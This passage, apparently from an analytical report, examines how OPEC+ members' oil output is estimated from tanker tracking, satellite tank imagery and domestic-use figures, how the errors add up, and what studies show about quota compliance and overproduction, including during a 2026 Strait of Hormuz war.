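3. If the tanker loaded at several ports, divide the cargo among them.
4. Identify the grade of crude from the terminal, or from people at the loading or receiving port.
5. Add up the month's cargoes and divide by the number of days.

Most of the secondary sources publish their estimates within a week of the end of the month, and some news agencies publish theirs on the last day of the month, before every ship has finished loading.

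For the second step, many trackers simply assume a standard cargo. Mollet and Al Muhanna give 2 million barrels for a very large crude carrier, 1 million for the next class down (Suezmax) and 600,000 to 650,000 for Aframax. S&P Global Platts' *Methodology and Specifications Guide Platts cFlow* (2017) describes a more detailed calculation:

cargo in barrels = draught change in centimetres × tonnes per centimetre × 7.33

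The middle number is the weight that pushes the hull down by one centimetre, by default 162 tonnes for a very large crude carrier. The last number converts tonnes of typical crude into barrels. If such a ship's draught increases by 11 metres, the formula gives 1,100 × 162 × 7.33, or about 1.31 million barrels. That is well short of a normal full cargo, because an empty tanker carries seawater as ballast and pumps it out while loading, so its draught changes by less than the weight of the oil would suggest. When the formula doesn't give a sensible answer, Platts assumes the tanker is 98% full.

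One question in the guide is about a tanker that loaded 1.7 million barrels when the system reported 1.3 million. Platts answers that estimates for single ships will vary but the monthly totals are reliable. Ballast could produce an error of that size, although the guide doesn't mention it. Another common cause of error is that crews enter the draught by hand and often don't update it after loading.

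Dividing a cargo between ports adds another source of error. If the draught readings are good, Platts divides the cargo in proportion to the change in draught at each port. Otherwise it may split the cargo evenly. If a tanker took on 600,000 barrels in one country and 400,000 in another, an even split would credit 100,000 of the first country's barrels to the second. An error of that size hardly matters for Saudi Arabia, but it is more than half a day's output for Gabon.

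Platts is right that errors in single cargoes partly cancel out. Finding every ship is therefore more important than measuring each one precisely. Suppose a country exports 3.35 mb/d in 50 full cargoes of 2 million barrels each month, and the estimate for each cargo has a standard error of 8%. If those errors are independent, the standard error of the total is 8% divided by the square root of 50, about 1.1% or 0.04 mb/d. Missing one ship, or assigning one that sailed at midnight on the 31st to the following month, would lower the estimate by 0.07 mb/d.

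### Tracked exports and official figures

Adland, Jia and Strandenes (2017), in *Are AIS-based trade volume estimates reliable?*, compared tracked crude exports with the official figures that governments had sent to JODI. Their data combined AIS signals with port agents' reports on cargoes, so they were better than AIS alone. The table shows how far tracked exports were above or below the official figures:

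| Exporter | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | −9.7% | −10.2% | −12.8% |
| Iraq | −20.7% | −5.7% | −10.6% |
| Iran | −42.0% | −16.6% | −11.6% |
| Nigeria | −22.6% | −4.6% | −8.8% |
| Angola | −0.8% | −0.9% | −1.6% |
| Venezuela | +42.8% | +29.5% | +34.6% |
| Twenty largest seaborne exporters | −4.8% | −0.1% | +5.4% |

The 2014 total matches almost perfectly because large errors cancelled out. Oil that leaves a country by pipeline often reaches a tanker somewhere else, so tanker tracking undercounts the producer and overcounts the country with the port. Turkey had no official crude exports in these figures, but tankers carried 249 million barrels from its ports that year. Which country the oil is attributed to doesn't matter for studying world supply, but it matters a great deal for a quota.

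The gap between Saudi Arabia's tracked and official exports was fairly steady from year to year, but the correlation between the monthly figures was only 52%, so adding 10% to each month's tracked figure would not have reproduced the official one. Adland and colleagues thought pipelines explained some of the difference but couldn't tell how much was measurement error. In 2014 the gap was 266 million barrels, or 0.73 mb/d, more than the entire quota of several OPEC+ members.

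Some of the errors were probably in the official data. The UAE's reported exports fell by half in 2015, from 934 million barrels to 468 million, while tracked exports barely changed. It is more likely that the official series was incomplete than that the country's exports actually halved. The comparison therefore measures the difference between two imperfect sources, which may be larger or smaller than the error in either.

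### Oil used at home

Refinery intake is usually the steadiest term. Analysts start from each refinery's capacity, assume a stable rate of use, and then look for news of accidents and maintenance. They can hear of a large shutdown within days, long before official intake figures appear in JODI. If a refinery that processes 400,000 b/d closes for ten days without anyone outside noticing, the estimate for that month will be 0.13 mb/d too high.

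Saudi Arabia is one of the few countries that still burn much crude to generate electricity. Mollet and Al Muhanna estimate that it burns 0.30 mb/d when demand is low and 0.65 mb/d at the height of summer, when air conditioners are running. Saudi Arabia reports the exact amount to JODI about two months late, so analysts first have to estimate it from earlier years. If the burn rises by 0.35 mb/d over four months, an analyst who expects the hot weather a month too early will overestimate output by about 0.09 mb/d.

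Iraq burned another 0.1 to 0.2 mb/d, and its oil ministry didn't publish the amount. An analyst who assumed 0.15 mb/d would be wrong by at most 0.05 mb/d, but could repeat that error for years without a later official figure to check against.

### Measuring storage tanks from space

Many crude tanks have a roof that floats on the oil, which reduces evaporation and keeps flammable gas from escaping. When the tank is full the roof is near the rim, and as the tank empties the roof sinks and the wall casts a longer shadow across it. A satellite photograph taken from almost directly above shows this shadow. Since the position of the sun is known for any time and place, simple trigonometry gives the depth of the roof:

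depth of roof below rim = length of shadow inside the tank × tangent of the sun's elevation

The tank's shadow on the ground gives the height of its wall in the same way. Michael Lapides of Orbital Insight, a firm that sold such estimates, summarised the method in *Data and analytics house of the year, Asia* as "the bigger the shadow the lower the volume".

If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and the inner shadow in a tank 20 metres high with a radius of 40 metres is 10 metres long, the roof is 10 metres below the rim and the tank is about half full. It holds π × 40² × 10 cubic metres of oil, or roughly 316,000 barrels. Five such tanks going from half full to full in a month would add about 0.05 mb/d to the country's estimated production.

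Photographs need daylight and a clear sky, and a satellite in low orbit passes over a given tank only now and then. Radar satellites provide their own illumination and can take images through cloud. *Monitoring of Oil Tank Filling with Spaceborne SAR using Coherent Scatterers* (Villamil Lopez and Stilla, 2021) explains how these images reveal the height of a tank's roof. The satellite views the tank at an angle and positions echoes in the image by their distance. Higher points are closer to the satellite, so they appear shifted towards it. A floating-roof tank produces three bright semicircles, one where the outer wall meets the ground, one at a walkway near the top and one where the inner wall meets the roof. The distances between them give the height of the tank and the position of its roof.

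Villamil Lopez and Stilla tested an automatic version on three radar images of Rotterdam from the summer of 2017. The program measured between 92% and 97% of the 96 floating-roof tanks correctly, depending on how much other information they gave it. They had no records from the tanks' operators, so they counted a measurement as correct if the program had drawn the semicircles in the right places. The result is therefore good evidence that the program interprets radar images well, but weaker evidence that it estimates the number of barrels accurately.

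The method measured changes in a tank's contents more accurately than the amount in it. At the satellite's viewing angle in this test, a one-metre error in the tank's radius shifted the estimated roof height by 2.23 metres, or about 70,000 barrels for the tank in the example. But estimating production requires only the change in level from one month to the next, and the height error cancels out of that change because it is the same in every image of the tank.

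Commercial coverage is now extensive. Craig, writing for the radar-data firm Ursa Space, said the firm measured more than 20,000 tanks in 123 countries every week. According to Energy Aspects' *Kayrros Crude Oil Inventories*, a rival service tracks 92% of the world's onshore crude stocks with 99% accuracy. Both claims come from sellers, and the accuracy figure is based on a comparison with radar measurements, which are themselves estimates. Still, precision has probably improved. Synspective, which operates radar satellites, says the error in measuring large movements has fallen from tens of centimetres to 1–5 centimetres. In the example tank, 5 centimetres of oil is about 1,600 barrels.

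Cameras and radar can't see into underground storage, and they can't show how much oil is in a tank with a fixed roof. A country that wanted to hide stocks would have reason to prefer both. Oil stored on ships can also be missed. Before the war in 2026, tankers in the Gulf were storing about 2 million barrels of crude. By late April they held more than 94 million, according to Prema, in *Middle East and Gulf of Oman Dark Crude Exports Methodology*, a note for clients of the tracking firm Kpler. That increase is equivalent to about 1.5 mb/d over two months. Someone who counted only ships leaving the Gulf and oil in tanks on land would have left the whole increase out of their production estimate.

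### A worked estimate

Suppose an invented country has a quota of 4.00 mb/d, and an analyst makes these estimates for one month:

| Term | Estimate (mb/d) | Standard error (mb/d) |
|---|---|---|
| Exports | 3.35 | 0.10 |
| Refinery intake | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Crude burned for power | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Change in stocks | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Production | 4.05 | 0.16 |

A standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate. Independent errors partly cancel, so the analyst squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root:

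√(0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.10²) = √0.025 ≈ 0.16

The estimate is 0.05 mb/d over the quota, which is about a third of its standard error. If the country had produced exactly its quota of 4.00 mb/d, the analyst would still get an estimate of 4.05 or more in about 38% of months. The result doesn't show whether the country kept to its quota, since the true figure could easily be anywhere from 3.74 to 4.36 mb/d.

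A country producing exactly its quota of 4.00 mb/d would get an estimate as high as 4.40 in fewer than one month in a hundred. If other members wanted to keep the chance of falsely accusing such a country below 5%, they would have to act only on estimates above about 4.26. They would then catch a country that overproduced by 0.4 mb/d about four times in five, but one that overproduced by 0.1 only about one time in six.

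Members could detect smaller violations by waiting. Over six months, random errors in exports and domestic use would shrink from 0.12 to 0.05 mb/d. The stock error would shrink even faster, because only the levels at the beginning and end of the period matter. An error of 0.10 mb/d in one month is 3 million barrels, which is less than 0.02 mb/d when spread over 180 days. The combined standard error would be about 0.053 mb/d, so members could act on an average excess of 0.09 mb/d. In monthly compliance reviews, however, they compare the quota with the least reliable version of the estimate.

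This assumes that errors are random and independent from month to month. If an analyst always overlooks 5% of exports, the production estimate will be 0.17 mb/d too low, however long the members wait.

### When the measurers consult one another

OPEC averages a panel of eight estimates from seven companies. The companies' errors are unlikely to be independent, so averaging probably reduces the error less than it would if they were. Seven independent estimates, each with a standard error of 0.16 mb/d, would have an average with a standard error of 0.06 mb/d.

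Mollet and Al Muhanna found that many of the secondary sources spoke to one another before settling on their numbers, as analysts at the EIA and IHS Markit routinely did. The sources could also see many of the others' published figures, and sometimes revised their own in response. Mollet and Al Muhanna called the result "something of an echo chamber". Even firms that never spoke to each other would share some errors, because they buy similar tracking data and talk to the same port officials.

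The variance of an average (the square of its standard error) depends on how closely the errors move together:

variance = σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

Here σ is the standard error of one estimate, n is the number of estimates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Nobody has measured ρ for the OPEC panel, because that would require knowing the true output. With an assumed ρ of 0.6 and n = 7, the bracket is 4.6, and the variance of the average is 0.66 times that of a single estimate. The standard error falls only from 0.16 to 0.13 mb/d, about the same reduction as from averaging one and a half independent estimates.

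| Number of estimates | Standard error if independent (mb/d) | Standard error if ρ = 0.6 (mb/d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Adding more firms that use the same kind of evidence soon stops improving the estimate. Replacing one of the seven with a firm that uses different evidence, such as customs records in the importing countries, could improve it more than adding another 93 like them.

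Consultation also makes the estimates look more accurate than they are. If the firms' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the seven figures would typically differ from their average by only about 0.10 mb/d. Anyone who took that spread as the size of each firm's error and assumed the errors were independent would calculate a standard error of 0.04 mb/d for the average, less than a third of the true one.

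Even so, the sources' monthly estimates of OPEC's total output differed by up to 1.5 mb/d in 2016. That was almost 5% of a total of about 33 mb/d, and more than the 1.2 mb/d cut that OPEC agreed to at the end of that year. Mollet and Al Muhanna looked for a difference in method that could explain the spread and didn't find one. Different treatment of condensate may have accounted for some of it. A wide spread doesn't disprove the echo chamber, since firms can share some errors and differ in others.

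The quality of the data also varied by country. In countries such as Nigeria and Angola, where foreign companies were partners in the oilfields, the sources had confidential contacts inside those companies. Iranian officials didn't talk to the press, and the country's shipping data were tightly held. The sources usually showed Qatari output as flat and missed occasional shutdowns, apparently because few readers were interested in Qatar. Averaging estimates from several sources can't correct for this inattention if the sources all have the same readers.

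Mollet and Al Muhanna concluded that tanker tracking was useful as a check but too weak to replace the secondary sources' other methods. Mollet had written for Platts and Argus, two of the organisations they studied, and might have been inclined to trust reporters over algorithms. But Adland and colleagues' figures for single countries support the same conclusion.

### Tracking since 2018

OPEC has since become much more willing to use tracking firms. Kpler and OilX joined its panel in 2025. OilX's platform combines conventional statistics with real-time satellite and shipping data, according to its parent company (Energy Aspects, 2025). Governments use commercial tracking too. The EIA bases its tables of oil shipments through the world's main straits partly on data from the tracking firm Vortexa. Using these firms' data has probably made the estimates faster and more detailed, but it also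 means an official figure and a commercial one may contain the same mistake.

Over the same period, more ships have been avoiding detection. In late 2024 S&P Global counted 889 tankers that may have carried sanctioned oil, about 17% of the world's tanker fleet by capacity. Many of them manipulate their AIS tracking signals. Ships linked to Iran often sailed without AIS until they were well into the Strait of Malacca, about 13 days from Iran's main export terminal, according to Energy Connects' *Dark Hormuz Transits Mount in Sign of Bigger Flows*.

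A delay of 13 days makes little difference while exports are steady, because the ships that reappear each month replace those that have just vanished, but it distorts estimates when exports change. If a country raised its exports by 0.5 mb/d on the first of the month, trackers who could see each ship only 13 days after it vanished would miss 6.5 million of the extra 15 million barrels at the end of the month, and would estimate the increase at about 0.28 mb/d. Secondary sources would have to publish their figures before they could correct the error.

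### What trackers missed in the Strait of Hormuz

Estimating exports became much harder when war began on 28 February 2026. Before the war, about 13.2 mb/d of non-Iranian crude passed through the Strait of Hormuz. At first, analysts treated almost all of the Gulf's exports as lost. MarineLink's *Lost Gulf Oil Since Start of Iran War is Less Than Previously Thought* (2026) described how tankers that got out were nearly impossible to spot, because ships were broadcasting false positions and the United States had restricted satellite imagery of the region. By June, oil had fallen below $90 a barrel, a lower price than analysts had expected in such a severe shortage, and evidence of the missing cargoes was accumulating.

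Kpler estimated that by May, tankers crossing the strait without AIS and transfers between ships outside it made up more than 80% of the non-Iranian crude trade from the Gulf. Its analysts looked for separate evidence that a tanker had loaded, that it had crossed the strait and, if it had passed the oil to another ship, that the transfer had taken place. Prema says that no single source was enough. Interference with satellite navigation made AIS positions unreliable, photographs helped only if they were taken during the event, and radar could locate a ship without identifying it. So Kpler compared these sources with reports from market contacts and the ports that received the oil.

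When Kpler could not trace a cargo to the terminal where it was loaded, it recorded the origin as unknown. By June, receiving ports and refiners had identified the grade of nearly 50 million barrels shipped in April and May, and more than 80% of that oil had come from the UAE. Kpler still didn't assign the remaining unknown cargoes to the UAE, although it thinks some other firms did. Prema calls Kpler's figures a "high-confidence floor".

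A firm that counts only proven cargoes will rarely accuse a country falsely of exceeding its quota, but its estimates will be too low whenever ships evade tracking, which helps countries that overproduce. A firm that assigns unknown cargoes to the most likely producer will be closer on average, but may blame the wrong government. The average of the two firms' figures would be hard to interpret, because one is a minimum and the other is a best guess.

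Visible shipping data often missed more oil than was at issue in any OPEC+ quota dispute. In May, Energy Aspects' *Why the Strait of Hormuz won't reopen overnight* used AIS-derived data to put non-Iranian crude flows through the Strait of Hormuz at 0.98 mb/d. Kpler's fuller count, which included crude transferred outside the strait, averaged 2.4 mb/d from the start of May to 11 June. In August the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said almost 9 mb/d of oil was leaving through the strait, while Kpler's figures for two recent weeks were 2.77 and 1.74 mb/d of crude, according to Russell's *The US Says More Oil is Leaving the Middle East* (2026). In early September Goldman Sachs estimated Gulf oil exports at 15 to 16 mb/d, when visible shipping data showed about 10, according to 鲍's *高盛：霍尔木兹通行量已恢复三分之二，每天有500万桶“暗船”流量*.

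| 2026 | Lower figure (mb/d) | Higher figure (mb/d) |
|---|---|---|
| May | 0.98, crude on AIS-derived data | 2.4, crude confirmed from several kinds of evidence, to 11 June |
| Early August | 1.74 to 2.77, crude, Kpler | Almost 9, all oil, US government |
| Early September | About 10, visible exports | 15 to 16, Goldman Sachs |

The figures in each row don't cover exactly the same oil, and the August pair is especially hard to compare. Wright didn't give the exact dates or say how the government had counted, and the US military was helping tankers through the strait, so the administration had a reason to publicise high numbers. But Argus Media reported that month that satellite images showed tankers crossing the strait that conventional tracking had missed. By September Wright was claiming more than 17 mb/d, and Goldman's estimate was closer to his figure than to the visible flow.

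Goldman also thought that the uncounted oil at sea had made the world's visible stocks look about 39 million barrels too low. If an analyst includes cargoes at sea in a country's stocks, finding a missed tanker may therefore raise both the country's exports and its stocks in the calculation, and the analyst has to avoid counting the oil twice. Kpler faces a similar risk when a shuttle tanker transfers its cargo to a larger ship, since both ships can appear to export the same barrels.

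Two Reuters reports published within a day of each other in October gave different impressions of the recovery in oil exports. *Middle East oil exports top pre-war levels in September* (2026) cited data from Kpler and Vortexa, while *Gulf Oil Flows Rise to Average 81% of Pre-war Rate in September* (2026) excluded Iran. Both could be right, since they may have used different regions or pre-war periods. In mid-November, *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) reported that vessel traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was still about 65% below its pre-war level, although oil exports were recovering. Ship counts had become a poor guide to exports, partly because Saudi Arabia and the UAE were sending some of their crude by pipeline to ports outside the strait.

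Kpler detected no Iranian crude exports in August, after the United States had reimposed its naval blockade, and Argus Media reported that Iran had cut production to match what it could refine and use at home. Exports were zero again in September. Even perfect tanker tracking could not have shown how much oil Iran produced in those months, because all of it went to refineries, power stations or storage. Iran's 2027 capacity figure will depend partly on estimates for those months.

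## How far members overproduce, and why

OPEC+ reports conformity for each member and also for the group as a whole. The group figure is:

group conformity = total cuts delivered ÷ total cuts promised

One member's extra cut can therefore hide another's excess, as in this invented group of three:

| Member | Baseline (mb/d) | Quota (mb/d) | Output (mb/d) | Cut promised (mb/d) | Cut delivered (mb/d) | Conformity |
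|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 160% |
| B | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| Group | 16.0 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100% |

The group took 0.8 mb/d off the market, so the 100% figure is a fair guide to its effect on the price. But B and C ignored their quotas completely. Adding up only the excesses would give 0.3 mb/d of overproduction.

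Conformity, the share of its promised cut that a member makes, also depends heavily on the size of that cut. A member producing 0.05 mb/d over its quota scores 90% if it promised to cut 0.5 mb/d, but another member the same amount over scores 0% if it promised to cut 0.05. Petroleum Economist compares output with the quota, so the second member would score 95% if its quota were about 1 mb/d, even though it hadn't cut anything. In May 2026 the magazine gave Kazakhstan 83% for producing 1.86 mb/d against a quota of 1.59. By OPEC+'s formula, Kazakhstan scored about −130%, because it had promised to cut 0.12 mb/d from a baseline of 1.706 but produced 0.15 above that baseline.

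That month the non-OPEC members with quotas had a combined compliance rate of 106%, despite Kazakhstan's overproduction. Petroleum Economist said large shortfalls in Bahrain and Sudan offset the Kazakh excess of 0.27 mb/d. But those two countries' quotas total only about 0.26 mb/d, so they could not have offset it even by producing nothing. Russia contributed far more, producing 9.00 mb/d against a quota of about 9.70 while Ukrainian drones were attacking its oil industry.

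### Restraint and inability

A country can deliver a cut because it holds oil back or because it can't produce the oil in the first place:

cut delivered = (baseline − capacity) + (capacity − output)

Only the second bracket is restraint. Two more invented countries show how badly conformity can mislead:

| | Declining producer | Expanding producer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (mb/d) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Quota (mb/d) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
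| Capacity (mb/d) | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Output (mb/d) | 1.5 | 1.85 |
| Conformity | 250% | 75% |
| Oil held back (mb/d) | 0 | 0.35 |

The expanding producer exceeds its quota, but it is the only one of the two that is holding anything back.

In 2026 the war limited how much most Gulf members could produce, as declining capacity does for other producers, so their high conformity is not evidence that they would have complied in peacetime.

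### Colgan's four tests

Nobody can observe what OPEC members would have produced without OPEC, so Colgan (2014) ran four indirect tests of whether OPEC restrains them, using data mostly from 1982 to 2009. Colgan concluded that it rarely if ever does. The energy specialist Michael Levi, in *Is OPEC a Paper Tiger?*, called the study impressive but thought this conclusion went much too far.

Colgan tested whether joining OPEC slows the growth of a country's oil output by comparing production in the five years before and after each country joined. Output grew at almost the same rate in both periods. Levi doubted that the earlier rate was the right comparison. Countries tend to join when their oil industries are taking off, so their growth might have accelerated without OPEC.

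Colgan also found that OPEC as a whole exceeded its quota 96% of the time, and that all but two members exceeded theirs more than 80% of the time. The nine main members averaged 10% over quota, or 1.8 mb/d, which was more than Libya produced in 2009. When a member did stay within its quota, it was often because of a strike or an accident.

Colgan's 10% figure is probably too high because he used EIA production data, which include lease condensate, and OPEC's quotas do not cover condensate. Dibooglu and AlGudhea's *All Time Cheaters versus Cheaters in Distress* used OPEC's published output figures and found an average excess of 3.4% between January 1986 and March 2004. That figure may be too low if members under-reported their output. The two studies also cover different years, so condensate may not explain the whole gap between their estimates.

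Quotas could limit output even if every member exceeded them, because ministers who expect members to overproduce by 5% can set the quotas 5% lower. Colgan therefore tested whether production changes when quotas do. For the nine main members together, changes in quotas explained at most 1.8% of the month-to-month variation in output. Among individual members, only Libya and Algeria showed a statistically significant link.

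Levi found this test more persuasive than the first two, but timing could still weaken the result. A member that followed every quota change exactly, but a month late, would show almost no correlation within the same month, and so would one that cut early because it expected a lower quota.

Colgan's last test compared depletion rates, meaning annual production divided by proven reserves, in 42 oil-producing countries from 1980. He looked at depletion because a cartel could restrict output over decades by drilling too little, even if no member obeyed its monthly quota. OPEC members depleted their oil more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Colgan controlled for investment risk, oil reserves per person and other factors such as war and sanctions. A country with a lot of oil per person can pay its bills without pumping quickly, whether or not it belongs to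 OPEC.

This test relies on declared reserves, which several members raised sharply during the quota talks of the 1980s. An exaggerated figure lowers a country's calculated depletion rate and raises its reserves per person, creating a link between the two that has nothing to do with production policy. Colgan got similar results with other measures of reserves, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

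### A cartel or a political club

Colgan argues that OPEC "sets easy goals and fails to meet even those", and that members keep the quotas because appearing to be a cartel brings them prestige. Leaders can take credit at home for high oil prices, and foreign governments give them more attention.

Colgan tested this by looking at which countries sent diplomats to one another between 1945 and 2000. OPEC members hosted diplomats from about nine more countries than comparable oil producers did, roughly the same difference as that associated with having nuclear weapons. Ecuador is the best single case because it joined, left and rejoined. Eleven countries began sending representatives there within two years of its joining in 1973. None did when it suspended its membership in 1992, and eighteen did in the five years after it returned in 2007.

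The diplomatic benefits of membership, such as hosting more embassies, help explain why countries stay in OPEC while ignoring its quotas. But OPEC could provide these benefits and also restrain its members' output a little, so the benefits don't show that the quotas have no effect.

Levi's main objection was to the depletion test. OPEC membership might lead a government to invest less in oil and therefore see less reason to attract foreign drillers. The country's investment risk would then partly result from membership, so controlling for that risk would remove some of the effect Colgan wanted to measure. Levi had no evidence that this happens and showed only that Colgan's method could not detect it.

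In Levi and Colgan's *Does OPEC Matter?*, Colgan replied that leaders in Nigeria, Ecuador, Venezuela and Iraq badly needed money and had repeatedly said they wanted to produce more. Levi answered that such countries reveal little about the Gulf producers, the members that most analysts believe hold back output.

They also disagreed about how to treat a result that is not statistically significant. Levi calculated that the depletion test still supported an effect of membership with about 75% confidence, below the 90% that political scientists usually require. This means that if membership had no effect, chance alone would produce an apparent restraint at least this large about a quarter of the time. It does not mean there is a 75% chance that OPEC matters. The result is weak evidence of restraint, but a trader or a government might reasonably act on it.

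Colgan had also estimated that members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6% less than the model predicted, which came to 1.6 mb/d in 2009, or 2% of the world market. Colgan argued that a cut of this size would raise the price by a few per cent at most in the long run. The short-run effect could be larger. In the invented example used earlier, a 1% change in supply moves the price by 5%, so a 2% cut would raise it by 10%. Levi agreed that the amount was small over the long run, but pointed out that members could have held back more in some years than their average over several decades.

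### Cheap oil left in the ground

Researchers can look for restraint by comparing production costs, without using quotas. In a competitive industry, the cheapest fields should produce first. Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker tested this prediction in *(Mis)Allocation, Market Power, and Global Oil Extraction*, using data on 13,248 fields from 1970 to 2014 that covered 92% of world output.

For each year, they worked out the cheapest way to produce the world's actual oil output. Their program ranked the fields by cost and drained them in order, cheapest first, until it reached that year's total. They then compared this minimum cost with what producers had spent.

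Much of the loss comes from timing. Suppose the world needs 100 million barrels now and another 100 million in ten years, and has one field that produces at $3 a barrel and another at $24. Draining both costs $2.7 billion in either order. But with future costs discounted at 5% a year, starting with the cheap field costs $1.77 billion in today's money, compared with $2.58 billion for starting with the expensive one.

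Oil from Saudi Arabia's Ghawar field, the world's largest, cost an average of about $3 a barrel to produce, while shale oil from the Bakken in North Dakota cost about $24. Yet in 2014 Saudi Arabia was depleting its fields at close to half the rate of the average field outside OPEC.

Asker and colleagues estimated that using the wrong fields had cost the world $744 billion in 2014 dollars, out of total production costs of $2,499 billion. They attributed 14.1% to 21.9% of the loss to market power. An earlier version of their paper, Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker's *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC* (2017), put this share at $105 billion to $163 billion. Taxes, wars and governments' wish to produce their own oil probably account for much of the rest.

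Errors in the cost data could make a sensible choice of fields look wasteful. To check for this, the calculation was repeated 50 times with every field's cost randomly changed by up to 50% in either direction. Most of the results were between $692 billion and $950 billion, so the total doesn't depend on a few precise figures.

The study is good evidence that OPEC countries left cheap oil in the ground while other countries pumped expensive oil. It is weaker evidence about OPEC's effect as an organisation, because Saudi Arabia had reason to hold back with or without quotas. Colgan's own estimates showed slower depletion in Saudi Arabia than in other members, although that result also just missed statistical significance. The two studies are therefore compatible if Saudi Arabia accounted for most of the restraint and the quotas did little to cause it.

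### Who overproduces

Dibooglu and AlGudhea calculated how far each member was above its quota in every month of their period:

| Member | Average | Lowest month | Highest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | +17.6% | −9.4% | +114.8% |
| Qatar | +5.0% | −51.7% | +75.0% |
| Saudi Arabia | +4.1% | −26.5% | +57.2% |
| Kuwait | +3.8% | −98.9% | +93.3% |
| Nigeria | +3.5% | −21.3% | +26.9% |
| Algeria | +3.0% | −9.2% | +68.8% |
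| Libya | +2.9% | −9.1% | +26.3% |
| Venezuela | +1.9% | −72.2% | +45.7% |
| Iran | +1.0% | −30.4% | +21.2% |
| Indonesia | −1.7% | −16.3% | +13.1% |
| OPEC | +3.4% | −17.3% | +33.8% |

Some of these averages include months when war or a strike cut production. Kuwait's lowest month almost certainly followed the Iraqi invasion of 1990, and Venezuela's came during the strike that began in December 2002. Leaving such months out would raise both countries' averages.

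Size doesn't explain the ranking well. Saudi Arabia exceeded its quota by a larger percentage than Algeria or Libya did, even though a small member keeps more of the profit on each extra barrel. Dibooglu and AlGudhea found no difference in behaviour between large and small producers, but Ghoddusi and colleagues found larger violations among small members. Sayadi and Rajabzadeh quote Ghoddusi and colleagues' average violations for 1995 to 2007 as about 3.2% for Saudi Arabia and 18.5% for Qatar.

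The Saudi figures in the two studies are close, but the Qatari ones are hard to reconcile. If Qatar was already averaging 18.5% over quota from 1995 to early 2004, it would have had to average about 9% below quota from 1986 to 1994 to bring the longer average down to 5.0%. A jump in overproduction after 2004 could also explain part of the gap, as could condensate, which Qatar produces in large amounts and some databases count as crude. The 18.5% figure is poor evidence that Qatar was among the worst offenders.

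Sayadi and Rajabzadeh report that Algeria was more than 50% away from its quota in 13 of 24 quarters between 2002 and 2006. Those years contain only 20 quarters, so one of the numbers must be wrong, but the violations were plainly much larger than Algeria's 3.0% average suggests.

### When they overproduce

A government that depends on oil revenue has a reason to pump more when the price falls, to make up for the lost income. If this were the main cause of overproduction, members would return to their quotas when the price recovered. Dibooglu and AlGudhea tested this by estimating how each member's overproduction responded to rises and falls in the oil price.

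After an ordinary-sized price change, Iran and Kuwait behaved as the budget explanation predicts. Libya, Nigeria, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE ended up over their quotas whether the price rose or fell. Indonesia and Venezuela ended up under theirs in both cases.

Improvements in compliance also faded quickly. When OPEC's overproduction fell below its usual level for a given oil price, the gap closed by about 35% each month and halved in less than two months. When overproduction rose above that level, the gap closed by only about 8% each month and took more than eight months to halve.

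For very large price changes, most members' behavior did fit the budget explanation. But Dibooglu and AlGudhea simulated these changes as shocks 100 times the ordinary size, far larger than any in their data, so this result depends heavily on their model.

The budget explanation and Ghoddusi and colleagues' finding that quotas restrain members mainly in bad times can both be right, because the first compares output with the quota and the second compares it with capacity. Suppose a member can produce 2.0 mb/d. In good times its quota is 1.95 mb/d and it pumps 2.0, which is 2.6% over the quota. In bad times ministers cut the quota to 1.7 and it pumps 1.8, which is 5.9% over the quota but 0.2 mb/d below capacity.

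### Do members copy one another?

Sayadi and Rajabzadeh studied nine members and found that their violations rise and fall together. A government may pump more when it sees the others doing so, but members also respond to the same events. If ministers cut every quota on the same day and members take two months to reduce output, all of them will exceed their quotas during those months even if none is copying the others. A fall in the oil price also puts pressure on all their budgets at the same time.

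A better test of copying is whether one country's excess helps predict another's later excess. Dibooglu and AlGudhea found no significant such link in either direction between Saudi Arabia and the other members. In their simulations, Saudi Arabia responded forcefully only when the others overproduced by an unusually large amount. Most of the shared movement may therefore come from shared circumstances, though their test would not detect one small member copying another.

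### Iraq, Russia and the UAE since 2024

In July 2024 OPEC published how far Iraq, Kazakhstan and Russia had exceeded their targets in the first half of that year. Each figure was the sum of six monthly excesses, so the table divides it by six to give the average. The table also shows later secondary-source estimates and Petroleum Economist's figures for May 2026.

| Period | Country | Target (mb/d) | Difference (mb/d) | Difference as a share of target |
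|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | Iraq | 4.00 | +0.20 | +5% |
| | Kazakhstan | 1.47 | +0.10 | +7% |
| | Russia | About 9.2 | +0.08 | +1% |
| March 2025 | Kazakhstan | 1.47 | +0.38 | +26% |
| May 2026 | Iraq | 4.33 | −2.93 | −68% |
| | Kazakhstan | 1.59 | +0.27 | +17% |
| | Russia | 9.70 | −0.70 | −7% |
| October 2026 | Iraq | 4.43 | +0.06 | +1% |
| | Russia | 9.95 | −1.28 | −13% |

Iraqi officials blamed part of the country's overproduction in 2024 on the semi-autonomous Kurdistan region, whose oil output the federal government did not control. This may have been true, but the quota applies to the whole country, and other members could not negotiate with the region separately.

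Russia's excess in 2024 was under 1% of its output, too small for outside estimates to establish with much confidence. By October 2026 it was producing 8.668 mb/d, according to Reuters, far below its target. Output rose by 41,000 b/d that month, when Ukraine attacked fewer refineries during an energy ceasefire that otherwise largely failed. The timing suggests that damage from the attacks, rather than deliberate restraint, was keeping Russian output down.

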